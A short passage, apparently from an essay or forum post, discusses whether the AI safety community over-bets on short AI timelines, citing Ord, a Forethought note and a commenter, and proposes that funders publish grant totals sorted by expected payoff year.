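The hardest part of dividing effort is knowing what the rest of the community is doing. Ord worries in *Broad Timelines* that people working on AI safety may already have gone beyond hedging and be betting on transformative AI arriving early, but he isn't sure. A reader of the forum version of Forethought's note, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, also had the impression that the community neglects medium and long timelines. tlevin doubts that the current split is far from what a forecast weighted towards early arrival would imply. None of them has measured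 the split, which large funders could start to do by sorting their recent grants by the year they expect each one to produce results and publishing the totals.
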